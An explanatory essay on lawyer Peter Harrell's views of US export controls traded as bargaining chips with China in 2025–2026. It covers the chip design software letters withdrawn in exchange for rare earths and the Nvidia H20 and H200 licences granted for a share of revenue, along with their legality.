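# Peter Harrell on export controls as bargaining chips in US–China trade talks, 2025–2026

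## Who Peter Harrell is, and why export controls were kept out of trade talks

An export control is a rule that bans the sale of certain goods, software or technology abroad, or requires a government licence for it. The United States has had a comprehensive system of export controls since 1949, chiefly to keep technology with military uses away from rivals. Until 2025, US officials usually told China that these controls were not open to negotiation. The second Trump administration abandoned that position. It restricted exports of chip design software and then lifted the restrictions in exchange for Chinese minerals, let chipmakers sell AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, and suspended a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies as part of a one-year trade truce. Peter Harrell, an American lawyer who worked on sanctions and export controls in two Democratic administrations,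 has commented on these deals from outside government.

Harrell joined the State Department in 2009 and was its deputy assistant secretary for counter threat finance and sanctions from 2012 to 2014, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace biography *Peter Harrell*. He then practised law and was an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. From January 2021 through 2022 he was senior director for international economics in the Biden White House, jointly appointed to the National Security Council and the National Economic Council. According to ITIF's *Peter Harrell*, he led the policy process for sanctions and export controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. The administration issued its chip controls on China while he was there, but Carnegie's account of his duties does not mention them.

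Harrell was a nonresident fellow at Carnegie by May 2024, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Peter Harrell Bio* (2024). He still held that post in August 2025, when he discussed the AI chip deal on a podcast from Lawfare, a law and national security publication for which he has also written. Carnegie now lists him as a former scholar. The Council on Foreign Relations identified him as a senior fellow in September 2026, when it published *Testimony From Peter Harrell on Tools to Counter the CCP’s Industrial Policy*, a summary of his evidence to Congress. While at Carnegie, he also advised companies and investors on legal and geopolitical risk, and the rules he comments on bind such clients.

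### How an export control works

Congress holds the constitutional power over foreign commerce and has delegated part of it to the president. The main statute for controlling exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications, is the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018. After its predecessor expired for the last time in 2001, presidents kept the system going under emergency powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). ECRA has no expiry date. The U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* (2019) allows controls "only to the extent necessary" either to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security, or to significantly further US foreign policy.

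The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, turns the statute into regulations and enforces them. To find out whether a sale needs a licence, an exporter first checks the product against BIS's Commerce Control List, which has nine categories and gives each entry a classification number, a description and the reason for the control. The exporter then checks the buyer against the Entity List, which names foreign companies and bodies to which exports need a licence, usually on national security grounds. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy must approve every addition and removal. Nearly all goods of US origin fall under the regulations, so BIS can stop even an ordinary product that is not on the control list if the recipient or the intended use is military.

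The Entity List has grown quickly. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, counts an average of 10 Chinese companies added per year from 2014 to 2018, 154 in 2023, and 264 in 2024. Many of the companies added in 2023 and 2024 were listed for helping Russia get around controls.

If the sale does need a licence, the exporter applies to BIS. ECRA, in the U.S. Code section *Administration of export controls*, forbids any fee for submitting, processing or considering the application, and the Constitution separately forbids taxes on exports. Within nine days, BIS must decide the case, return it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may review any application, and a department that has received one has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If it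 doesn't respond in that time, the regulations treat it as having no objection. Departments that disagree can appeal through two committees to a board of cabinet secretaries and finally to the president. The whole process is supposed to take no more than 90 days, but requests for information can pause the count, and the president has no deadline. In practice, reviews often take much longer. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, 56 percent reported average review times of more than 180 days.

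BIS also has a faster instrument, the "is informed" letter, which tells a named company that it now needs a licence to sell particular items to particular customers or destinations. BIS does not have to publish a rule first, and the items need not have been controlled before. Venable's *BIS Issues Guidance* (2024), a law firm's note, explains that the letter also sets out how BIS will treat applications, from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial, and that a company which ships without the licence breaks the export regulations just as if it had ignored a published rule. BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, weeks before a formal rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). Officials can impose or withdraw a requirement in a day by private letter, which helps to explain why they used this method in May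 2025, when they wanted to put pressure on China quickly.

### The chip controls of October 2022

The formal rule that followed the 2022 letters is the core of US technology policy toward China. The rule, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), added certain high-performance chips, computers containing them, and some chipmaking machines to the Commerce Control List. It required licences for any controlled item bound for a Chinese supercomputer or for a Chinese factory making logic chips of advanced design at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM memory of 18 nanometres or less, or NAND flash memory with 128 layers or more. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned factories and judge those owned by multinationals case by case. The rule also barred Americans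 from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence and covered some products made outside the United States with American technology.

BIS justified the controls on security grounds, arguing that China used such chips to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the approach as a "high fence around a small yard". *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison with Cold War controls, explains the phrase as cutting off only advanced technology with military relevance while other trade continued. Beijing saw the controls as economic coercion meant to hold back China's technological rise. According to CSIS, critics in the United States and allied countries worried that the controls would keep expanding to cover more technology.

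### The refusal to negotiate

If the controls were there for security, China could not get them lifted by offering concessions in return. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo took this position in Beijing in August 2023, when Chinese leaders asked her to reduce the controls. "We don't negotiate on matters of national security," she told reporters, as McDonald (2023) reported in *Gina Raimondo's double message to China*. She agreed only to exchange information about how the controls worked. Republicans wanted an even harder line. Eleven days earlier, four members of Congress had written to her, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty (2023), that export control policy toward China "should not be up for negotiation, period". They objected even to a working group on the subject, arguing that China had long presented dialogues as concessions and had no intention of changing the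 policies that had led to the controls.

The main argument for this position is credibility. An official who blocks a chip sale on security grounds asserts that the sale would be dangerous. If the government then permits the sale in exchange for an economic concession from China, other governments have reason to doubt that assertion. The CSIS scholars think the damage is greatest among allies, and that seems right, because controls work best when several supplier countries apply them together. ECRA itself includes this point, along with a statement that unilateral controls on widely available items are generally less effective. The Netherlands, home to ASML, whose lithography machines print the patterns on advanced chips, adopted controls comparable to the American ones. An ally that has given up sales at Washington's request looks foolish if Washington later trades away its own restriction.

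Negotiating over export controls can also set a precedent. Geoffrey Gertz, a CNAS fellow and former National Security Council official, wrote in June 2025 that he had no strong view on whether the particular controls then under discussion mattered for security. But he worried that the United States had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls" and that China and others would keep pushing, according to *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*, a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics.

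This separation was a convention, not a legal requirement. ECRA's statement of policy does not mention trade negotiations, and "foreign policy" can be read broadly. But officials may use the statute's authority only to further its stated objectives, so a new control created purely as leverage is harder to defend than the relaxation of an old one. Export controls were also never fully separate from diplomacy. Congress loosened them during the détente of the 1970s, and in 1977 it told the government to weigh a country's "present and potential relationship to the United States" and to stop treating Communist rule as decisive. The convention ruled out only giving up a particular security control in exchange for a particular concession.

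### ZTE and other exceptions

CSIS overstates the case when it claims that export controls "were never treated as bargaining chips" before the recent shift. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and phones, because it had broken an earlier settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American parts, so the ban threatened its survival. On May 13 President Trump tweeted, "Too many jobs in China lost." He said he and Xi Jinping were working together on a way to save the company, as the Benton Institute's *Commerce Dept Lifts Ban on US Suppliers Selling to Chinese Firm ZTE* recounts.

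Two days later, 33 Senate Democrats protested in a letter that the president was undermining a "historically sharp distinction" between export control enforcement and routine trade decisions, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Letting ZTE Off the Hook, Again?*. Commerce still settled with ZTE in June. Nextgov's *U.S. reverses ZTE ban* (2018) reported that the company agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, on top of the $892 million it had already paid, and to accept ten years of US oversight with American officials inside the company. Commerce lifted the ban on July 13, which the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts ban on ZTE* (2018) described as a key Chinese demand amid the trade dispute. The Senate had put tough ZTE sanctions into a defence bill, but Congress dropped them later that month, according to *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China’s ZTE* (2018).

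The settlement let officials describe the reversal as enforcement, and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross called it the largest penalty BIS had ever levied. But Trump said the move was meant to help the trade negotiations, according to the South China Morning Post's *Donald Trump gets his way as US lifts ZTE ban*. ZTE was therefore a precedent for 2025, but a limited one, because the ban punished one company for breaking an earlier settlement and did not rest on a finding that a class of technology was too dangerous to sell to China.

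The Biden administration made its own exception in November 2023, when it took the Institute of Forensic Science, part of China's Ministry of Public Security, off the Entity List to win Chinese help against fentanyl, as Ching (2023) reported in *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation*. A senior Commerce official later testified that the listing had been "an impediment to getting China's cooperation", according to the South China Morning Post's *China ‘not willing’ to cooperate on fentanyl crisis until institute was removed*. Four Republican senators, including J.D. Vance, the future vice president, demanded that the administration relist the institute. Washington wanted police cooperation rather than a trade concession, which fits ECRA's foreign policy purpose better, but it still lifted a restriction at China's request in return for help on another matter. Even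 Raimondo's visit to Beijing came with a gesture, as the administration removed 27 Chinese companies from a restricted list on the day it announced the trip (The Washington Times, 2023).

### Harrell's questions of 2020

Harrell had raised doubts about the purpose of export controls before he entered the White House. He published a short commentary for CNAS, *Export Controls Are Bigger and Broader. But Are We Safer?*, on August 13, 2020, when the first Trump administration was using the Entity List against Huawei and a growing number of other Chinese companies. He noted rising calls in Washington to use controls to preserve America's overall technological lead, not only its military one. He asked whether controls should serve only national security and foreign policy or also be "a tool to maintain economic preeminence." He also asked whether their growing use was driving research and development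 out of the United States, whether unilateral controls worked, and how Washington could bring allies in.

He did not answer these questions, but concluded that controls are likely to be effective only if policymakers have clear answers to guide them. His only evidence supports caution but falls well short of a case against controls. In a 2014 Commerce Department study, many American space companies said that earlier controls had hurt their industry by encouraging other countries to develop the technology themselves. The commentary does not discuss trading controls for concessions, so it is not an early verdict on the bargains of 2025. Its first question is still relevant to them, because a government that uses controls for economic advantage has a harder time explaining why it should exclude them from negotiations about economic advantage.

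### Rare earths as China's lever

For years China asked for talks on export controls and the United States could safely refuse. Refusing became riskier because of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, cars, aircraft and weapons. China dominates both the mining and the processing of these metals, and it has created the legal means to use that dominance as leverage. Its Export Control Law of 2020 closely follows the American model, with lists of controlled items and restricted entities. In 2023 China began to require licences for exports of other materials, such as gallium and germanium.

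After Trump announced very high tariffs on April 2, 2025, Beijing added several medium and heavy rare earths to its control list, requiring licenses for shipments to every country. Exports slowed at once and, according to CSIS, stopped entirely in mid-May. When China imposed targeted controls on Japan in January 2026, its rare earth shipments there fell 78 percent in the first two months.

Like American chip controls, China's magnet controls require a licence for something the other side's industry needs and cannot soon make for itself. But China's controls are probably easier to bargain with. A chip control meant to slow China's military works only while it stays in force, so lifting it harms US security if the original reasoning was sound. China can withhold magnets for a few weeks, obtain a concession and resume sales with its hold on the market largely intact.

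In his September 2026 testimony, Harrell cited China's 2025 cutoff of rare earths and argued that the United States cannot suddenly end dependencies built up over 15 to 20 years without shutting down its manufacturing. Other supplies have to grow first, and he pointed to Defense Department grants, loans, equity stakes and purchase agreements for neodymium, a rare earth used in magnets, and to the need to work with Canada, Brazil and prospective sites in Africa. The hearing was about import controls, and the published summary records no view from him on whether Washington should relax export controls in exchange for rare earths. Still, his timescale suggests why officials who needed magnets in the spring of 2025 looked for something to trade.

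## May to July 2025: chip design software is restricted, then traded back

The dispute that led to the software letters began on April 4, 2025, when China introduced licences for seven rare earth metals and for magnets, two days after Trump's tariff announcement. GSIS's *Strategic Minerals, Strategic Leverage* lists the metals as dysprosium, terbium, yttrium, gadolinium, samarium, lutetium and scandium. American tariffs on many Chinese goods then climbed to 145 percent. The two governments announced a truce on May 12, after talks in Geneva.

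They soon disagreed about what it meant. China had promised to pause or lift the "non-tariff countermeasures" it had adopted since April 2. According to RANE's *U.S.-China Framework to Implement Trade Deal Will Only Temporarily Ease Tensions* (2025), Washington apparently took this to mean that rare earths would flow without interruption. According to CSIS's *London Calling*, Chinese officials replied that the licences dealt with possible military uses of the minerals and were therefore compatible with the agreement. The wording gave their argument some support, since the licences applied to shipments to every country. But the timing strongly suggests that the rules were a response to American tariffs, and The Asia Group's *Industry Risks and Responses to China’s Export Controls* describes them that way.

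Beijing also objected to guidance the Commerce Department issued the day after the Geneva meeting, which said that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. Anger over the guidance led Chinese officials to clamp down on rare earths again, according to *In China Truce on Tariffs and Rare Earths, National Security Controls*, a news report from the autumn. Carmakers around the world ran short of magnets, and US officials looked for something to withhold in return.

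### The letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens

They chose electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to lay out a chip's circuits and test the design before it is manufactured. Designers need it for Nvidia's best processors and for simple parts that regulate power. According to TrendForce (2025), the American companies Synopsys and Cadence had 31 and 30 percent of the world market in 2024, and Germany's Siemens, which entered the business by buying an American company, had 13 percent. China accounted for more than 10 percent of the three companies' sales. Chinese chip designers depended far more heavily on foreign software, which held about 70 percent of China's EDA market, according to industry sources cited in Yicai's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump*.

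BIS notified the companies of the restrictions by "is informed" letter, over six days that Transport Topics called chaotic. Siemens's letter was dated May 23. On May 28, after press reports of a ban, Cadence's shares closed down 10.7 percent and Synopsys's 9.6 percent, according to a news report posted on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum. That day, Synopsys's chief executive told analysts that the company had not received a letter, and Synopsys reaffirmed its revenue forecast. Synopsys received its letter on May 29. It then suspended the forecast and, according to Reuters as cited in Schnitger Corp's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025), stopped taking new orders in China.

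Cadence said in a public filing that its letter required a licence to export, re-export or transfer electronics software under control number 3D991, or related technology under 3E991, if any party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. Vendors had usually been able to sell such items to ordinary commercial customers in China without a licence. BIS cited an "unacceptable risk" that the products would serve a military end use.

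Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* called it a novel step to use such a letter against the whole of China, though BIS had done something similar with Nvidia's H20 chip in April. The article also noted that Chinese customers could keep running software already installed on their own machines, but vendors could no longer send them updates or patches, or provide other services. A design team could therefore finish much of its current work, but would have more trouble as manufacturing processes changed and its tools fell out of date.

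The software letters were part of a larger package. Commerce revoked licences or imposed new requirements for some jet engine technology and nuclear materials, and it restricted ethane, a component of natural gas used to make plastics. The State Department moved to revoke Chinese students' visas. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in some cases Commerce acted without telling officials at other agencies who would normally take part.

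### London, and the end of the licence requirement

Trump and Xi spoke by phone on June 5 and agreed to send negotiators to London. Before the talks opened, China had begun to approve rare earth exports faster, and some Chinese customers had regained access to EDA servers, according to The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* (2025). On June 9, the first day of talks, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, told CNBC that he expected the United States to ease export controls and China to release rare earths in volume "immediately after the handshake," The Washington Times (2025) reported. He and other officials excluded Nvidia's advanced chips from the offer.

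The negotiators reached a framework after two days, but the terms remained unclear for more than two weeks. On June 26 both governments announced a deal. China would speed up its reviews of rare earth licences, and the United States would reverse its recent controls and continue to admit Chinese students. Hawkins reported in *US lifts chip design software curbs on China in trade deal* that China had to move first. Washington let ethane tankers sail to Chinese ports in late June and dropped the licence requirement the following week.

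On July 2 Synopsys received a second letter from BIS that rescinded the first with immediate effect, ending a 34-day restriction. Siemens and Cadence learned that their restrictions had also been lifted. Siemens immediately restored full access for its Chinese customers, while Synopsys and Cadence began restoring access for theirs.

### A control made to be traded

A government that trades away a security control gives up some protection, so the deal makes sense only if the concession it gets in return is worth more. When a government instead blocks a sale to have something to trade, the block itself brings no benefit, and the government comes out ahead only if the other side makes a concession to have it lifted. Its own companies lose business every day in the meantime, so it wants a deal soon, and the other side may be able to wait if it can see this.

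The ethane curbs gave the United States little leverage, even though China took nearly half of American ethane exports in 2024. Ethane supplied only 8 to 10 percent of the raw material for China's ethylene production, and China's newest plants can switch to naphtha, an oil product. Philip Luck, in CSIS's *U.S.-China Trade Talks in London* (2025), estimated that China would lose at most 5 to 6 percent of its ethylene capacity in the short term if the supply were cut off completely. Loaded tankers sat idle off Houston, and American exporters lost about $2 million a day. EDA software was a much better source of leverage because Chinese companies had few good substitutes and the American vendors earned most of their money outside China.

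Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick openly described the US measures as retaliation. He told CNBC on June 11 that when China "pulled out their card of these rare earth magnets", the United States had to play its own card, and that under Trump the country was "strong enough to annoy you back equally". He did not mention military end uses. He was speaking about the whole package of measures, not just chip design software, and he spoke after the framework was agreed, when he had a reason to present the controls as a clever move. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, described the London talks as an effort to make China comply with the Geneva agreement.

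Still, the way officials handled the software controls supports Lutnick's version. They told the companies little about what was allowed, a question BIS normally works out at length when it writes a rule. Hassett said the controls might be eased barely two weeks after the letters went out. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, had thought the ban too disruptive to be permanent and judged it a negotiating tactic. CSIS called the measures "seemingly intentionally fleeting controls" and considered them new in US policy toward China. Trump had also bargained over ZTE's punishment, but in that case the company had broken a settlement.

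Lutnick's explanation fits poorly with the letters. BIS had told Cadence that the shipments posed an unacceptable military risk, and five weeks later it let them resume without suggesting that the risk had changed. Officials could defend the measure under the Export Control Reform Act's foreign policy purpose, since restoring magnet supplies is plausibly such a purpose, but they gave Cadence a different reason. Companies that later receive a letter with the same finding have some reason to doubt it.

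None of this settles how useful the control was, because a measure that officials pick as a bargaining chip could still have done real good if they had kept it. Some China hawks in Washington had wanted to restrict EDA software on security grounds for years, and when the letters went out, industry officials saw little reason to doubt that the restriction would stay.

### Did the United States get a good price?

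One argument for the bargain is that every control Washington lifted was only weeks old, while the limits on Nvidia's chips and on chipmaking equipment stayed in place. Bloomberg reported that some China hawks were relieved because they considered the concessions lower priority. In return, American manufacturers got magnets, and faster clearances in the last weeks of June steadied prices and delivery schedules, according to the Lowy Institute's *US-China rare earth talks*. In October, an analysis by CNAS (2025) accepted the easing of controls as a possible "carrot in trade negotiations", provided officials chose controls whose removal would not endanger security.

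It is harder to say how much the software letters contributed to the result. China's approvals picked up after the presidents' call, but Washington was also holding back ethane, jet engine parts and student visas, and no one outside Beijing can tell which of these mattered. China also conceded little, agreeing only to process applications faster while keeping the licensing system. US officials believed that Beijing had already promised these supplies in Geneva. The relief did not last, because in October, after a new dispute, China announced much broader rare earth rules.

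Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China, thought the administration had conceded too much. He told Bloomberg that EDA software was one of the few inputs to Huawei's chip development that Washington had left unrestricted, and that restricting it "would have dealt a decisive blow" to the company's schedule for designing its next generation of chips. If he was right, the administration gave up a serious constraint on China's most important chip company to recover something it had been getting freely in March.

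That seems too strong. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, so American vendors already needed a licence to sell it design software. The letters could add to this mainly by reaching unlisted subsidiaries, design partners and other companies that might pass the tools along. That gap may have been large, but Fedasiuk's published remarks do not show its size. Wccftech's *US decision to ban the sale of chip design equipment to China* relays a Financial Times report that tools from the Chinese company Empyrean were good enough for chips at 7 nanometres and above, and that Chinese organisations used pirated copies of American software. These alternatives would have softened a ban more for older designs than for the most advanced ones, which Fedasiuk had in mind, but the restrictions lasted only 34 days, too short a time to measure their effect.

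A brief ban may have been worse for the United States than either a lasting one or none. It did not hold back Chinese chip design for long, but it showed every Chinese customer that Washington could cut off their tools overnight. Shares in two Chinese EDA companies, Primarius and Semitronix, rose 20 percent on May 29, though Semitronix lost part of that gain the next day, and share prices reflect only investors' guesses about future sales. But according to Hawkins, the American vendors also feared that customers would look for other suppliers or build their own tools even after sales resumed.

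The greater harm is probably the effect on Beijing's expectations. China had restricted magnets, and within three months the United States was willing to bargain over export controls. The Strategist, a publication of an Australian defence think tank, warned on July 25 that this would encourage Beijing to ask for more. By then Nvidia had announced that Washington would soon let it sell the H20 again. The talks also discouraged new controls. Even before the London meeting, officials were debating how to time sanctions on Chinese technology companies, and a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, to avoid upsetting the negotiations. In late July a technology policy researcher told Export Compliance Daily that the administration seemed to be avoiding new restrictions on chipmaking equipment for the same reason.

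But Beijing had not yet shown that it could bargain away an established security control. The July deal only restored access to software that Chinese companies had been free to buy in May. When Washington later suspended the 50 percent rule, former officials and analysts called the suspension one of the first American concessions on national security technology controls in a trade negotiation, which suggests that they gave the software deal little weight.

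### What Harrell's later remarks add

Harrell is not known to have discussed the software letters or their withdrawal in any article or interview, though he may have done so on social media. Some of his later comments on other deals are relevant to the episode.

In August, on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast (Rozenshtein, Egan et al., 2025), Harrell observed that the details of recent trade deals with the European Union and Japan were hazy, and that Washington and the foreign governments often described them quite differently. He did not mention the Geneva truce, but it failed in the same way, because each side interpreted a promise to its own advantage.

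He also said in that conversation that officials could tailor an export control to a security threat, for example by requiring a weaker chip or restricting particular end users. The software letters were poorly tailored by that standard, because they covered every party in China, including companies that design power regulators. BIS could answer that any customer might pass the software to a military user. But it later withdrew the letters entirely instead of narrowing them to the customers that worried it most, and returned to its older rules for listed companies and military users.

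In January 2026 Harrell told the interview podcast Statecraft that Trump had begun 2025 by pressuring China, then decided in the second half of the year that he wanted a détente, "something that more resembles a managed trading relationship than a high-pressure campaign." The timing of the software restrictions is consistent with this, since BIS sent the letters in May and withdrew them on July 2. It is equally consistent with Lutnick's account, in which the administration had always meant to give the software back.

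## August 2025 to January 2026: licences to sell AI chips for a share of the revenue

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker AI chip for China, to comply with American export controls. It introduced the chip in late 2023, after Washington had restricted the company's best AI chips in October 2022 and later tightened the limits. The H20 had much less raw computing power than those chips, which made it a poor choice for training large AI models. But its strong memory made it very good at inference, the work of running a finished model for users, according to *Back to the Future*, a note by the research firm Rhodium Group. The Biden administration debated the chip but left its sale to China legal.

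BIS restricted Nvidia's H20 chip by "is informed" letter on April 9, 2025, the day Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met the president on July 10, and four days later the company announced that the White House had given it "assurances" of licences. On August 11 Trump told reporters that he had said to Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something", had asked for 20 percent of the H20's China revenue, and had settled for 15. AMD, a rival chipmaker, would pay the same share of China revenue from its MI308. Some BIS employees, including lawyers, first learned of the arrangement from the news, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*.

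In December Trump offered Nvidia the same kind of deal for the much more capable H200, this time for 25 percent of revenue, and said the approach would also apply to AMD and Intel. Huang told two House committees a year later that he had countered Trump's opening demand of 50 percent with 15 percent, as Cameron reported in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (2026).

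The administration put the H200 deal into law in two steps. On January 14, 2026, Trump proclaimed a 25 percent import tariff on certain advanced chips. On January 15, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review, provided an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips first. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China now has to pass through the United States, where Nvidia pays the tariff.

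### Was the H20 part of the bargain with China?

Officials have contradicted each other on whether the US eased chip controls in exchange for rare earths. Just after the London talks in June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Senate that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". In July, Lutnick suggested that allowing H20 sales was a concession in return for magnets, and officials claimed for the first time that they had always meant the April ban as a bargaining chip. In August, Trump said that Huang had asked for the licences and that the H20 was "obsolete" anyway.

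Bessent spoke before the reversal, so he may have described the London talks accurately even though the policy later changed. Lutnick's version is harder to reconcile with the August deal. If China had already traded magnets for the chips, Trump would not have been free to withhold them until Huang agreed to pay a share of the revenue. The licences were still quite possibly an informal gesture toward Beijing, and the date of the April letter suggests that the trade war had something to do with the ban. But unlike the withdrawal of the chip design software letters, the H20 licences don't look like part of a clear exchange.

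Harrell offered a simpler explanation on the podcast with Rozenshtein and colleagues. He thought Trump had accepted the argument that selling the H20 was safe and then "saw an opportunity to get a cut". He declined to psychoanalyse the president, but he thought the policy reflected Trump's preference for taxing trade over taxing income and his tendency to regard revenue from trade as free to the United States. Harrell considers that view of trade revenue wrong.

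### Harrell's case against the payment

Harrell's first objection was that granting export licences for a share of the revenue was unprecedented. In an NPR interview, published by WUGA as *A look at the deal to allow Nvidia chip sales to China*, he said the government had traditionally issued export licences for free, or for a few thousand dollars in processing costs. The closest comparison he found was the State Department's registration fee for arms exporters, about $4,000 a year, which pays for the staff who review the paperwork.

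His more important argument, which he made to Export Compliance Daily, is that taking a share of the revenue "creates perverse budgetary incentives", because agencies that want the money may approve licences that harm national security. Licensing officials used to ask whether a sale would harm national security, and the Treasury got nothing extra if they approved it. Suppose a company now applies to sell $1 billion of chips to China. Approval brings the government $150 million at a 15 percent share, or $250 million at 25 percent, and refusal brings nothing. The revenue is certain and easy to count, but the harm to security is a matter of judgement and may not appear for years.

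The rates make the problem worse because the government collects $100 million more on each billion dollars of H200 sales than on the same value of H20 sales, and the H200 poses the greater risk.

Harrell's position is in some tension with his comment on the podcast that the deal would not raise a huge amount of money. His fellow guest Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, estimated the government's share at hundreds of millions of dollars, although his own figure of about $15 billion in lost H20 sales would yield more than $2 billion. Either sum is small next to the federal budget, and it goes to the Treasury, so a BIS official gains nothing personally by approving a licence. The incentive is therefore probably weaker inside the licensing office than Harrell's phrase implies, and stronger in the White House, where a president who likes to announce revenue can tell the office what to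 do.

Later events are consistent with his warning but don't prove it. Within four months the administration had approved a better chip, the H200, for a higher share of the revenue. But according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the decision also followed Trump's autumn summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang. Either could explain the approval even if revenue played no part.

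Harrell also pointed out that the payment does nothing about the danger that export controls are meant to address. A Chinese buyer can do the same things with an H20 whether or not Nvidia sends 15 percent of the price to Washington. A control tailored to the threat would at least reduce the risk. Janet Egan of CNAS suggested on the same podcast that American cloud companies could rent computing power to Chinese customers, since Washington could later cut off the service but cannot recall a chip.

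This seems to be his strongest objection, because it holds whether or not the H20 is safe to sell. If the chip is safe, the government has no security reason to restrict it and is just taxing a legal business. If it isn't, taxing the sales doesn't reduce the security risk.

### A surcharge on dependence

The administration defended the sales mainly by arguing that China should stay dependent on American technology. Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack", which would deny Huawei a home market without American competition. Nvidia argued that the United States must not repeat its loss of leadership in 5G telecommunications. Huang later called access to China "a big gift" and estimated that the market American companies had left was worth about $100 billion a year.

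Harrell apparently thought the payment worked against this aim. TBPN Digest's *Former Biden White House official Peter Harrell* (2025) reports him as saying that a levy makes American chips more expensive compared with Huawei's, when a government that wants customers to become dependent on American chips should want them to be cheap. The digest is an automated summary of an interview and quotes none of his words, and the argument appears in neither the NPR nor the Lawfare transcript, so this attribution is less certain than the others.

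The argument depends on who pays the 15 percent. On Lawfare, Harrell said Nvidia probably expected to recover the money from its customers, but that the chips cost little to make and the company would keep a high margin even if it absorbed the whole charge. In that case Chinese buyers would notice no difference. Egan had read that Nvidia was already discounting its chips in China to win market share, which suggests that it would absorb at least part of the charge.

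Beijing has turned out to be a much bigger obstacle to sales than price, and it restricted imports when the H200 became available. Rhodium had warned in July 2025 that Chinese leaders would not leave their AI industry dependent on a rival, and that Chinese energy efficiency rules already technically barred H20 installations. It also pointed out that releasing better chips as Huawei improves gives China a further reason to support Huawei, because each advance persuades Washington to relax its controls again.

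### How much did the H20 matter?

Harrell was less certain about the H20 chip than about the payment. He told NPR that selling it posed a national security risk, but he accepted Trump's point that it was two or three years out of date. It was still better than anything China could make. According to the TBPN summary, he went somewhat further, saying that the H20's age made continued restriction harder to defend and that Huang's argument was coherent and made in good faith. On Lawfare, he deferred to Egan and Winter-Levy on questions about AI.

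Egan and Winter-Levy were both more worried. Egan explained that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rely heavily on the kind of memory the H20 has. More inference also lets a developer generate training data and run experiments for its next model. Winter-Levy cited the administration's estimate that Huawei could make only about 200,000 AI chips a year. Rhodium noted that others put the figure at 700,000 or more once they counted components Huawei had obtained from TSMC through front companies. With supplies that short, even an ageing chip could add a good deal to China's capacity.

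The TBPN summary is also the only source for Harrell's account of why the Biden team was stricter. Important officials reportedly believed that AI with roughly human-level general ability might be only a few years away and that a lead of 12 to 18 months in computing power was therefore worth large commercial losses. Harrell was in the White House when the first controls came out, so he is a plausible witness. But the same officials left the H20 on sale until the end of their term. Winter-Levy thought they would probably have banned it with another year in office.

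### The effect on allies

Egan thought the revenue share would be unpopular in the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that had joined the United States in restricting exports of chipmaking equipment, because the United States had asked them to bear a cost and was now letting its own companies sell for a fee.

CNAS had already tried to simulate this kind of reaction in a trade war game. Emily Kilcrease, who directs the centre's economic security programme, recounted in Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to De-Risk From China* that the teams playing other countries "froze" their efforts to reduce their dependence on China once the American team put a deal with Beijing first. She wondered how far the result would carry over to the real world.

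Allied governments have a commercial reason to loosen their controls. Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, noted that Chinese customers account for nearly 30 percent of ASML's sales, and asked why the Dutch or the Japanese would keep sacrificing that market for a policy that Washington was undermining. Yet neither she nor Kilcrease names a government that has loosened a control in response, and the Dutch expansion of controls that she mentions came in April 2025, before the deal. The damage to allied cooperation is still a prediction, though a reasonable one. It may first appear when an ally refuses the next American request, which would be harder to observe than the repeal of an existing rule.

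### Is the arrangement legal?

Harrell thought the August deal was probably illegal if the payment was a condition of the licence, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee in connection with an application. He made this conditional because nobody outside the deal had seen its terms. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licences did not mention the payment. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under Biden, said the legal authority was "murky" even if the payments were side deals.

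A separate problem is the Constitution's Export Clause, which reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Harrell believed a challenger should win on this point, but he saw that the government could argue that the H20 is not an export from any American state, because it ships to China from Taiwan. Nvidia does export the chip's design from the United States, but a design may not count as an "article".

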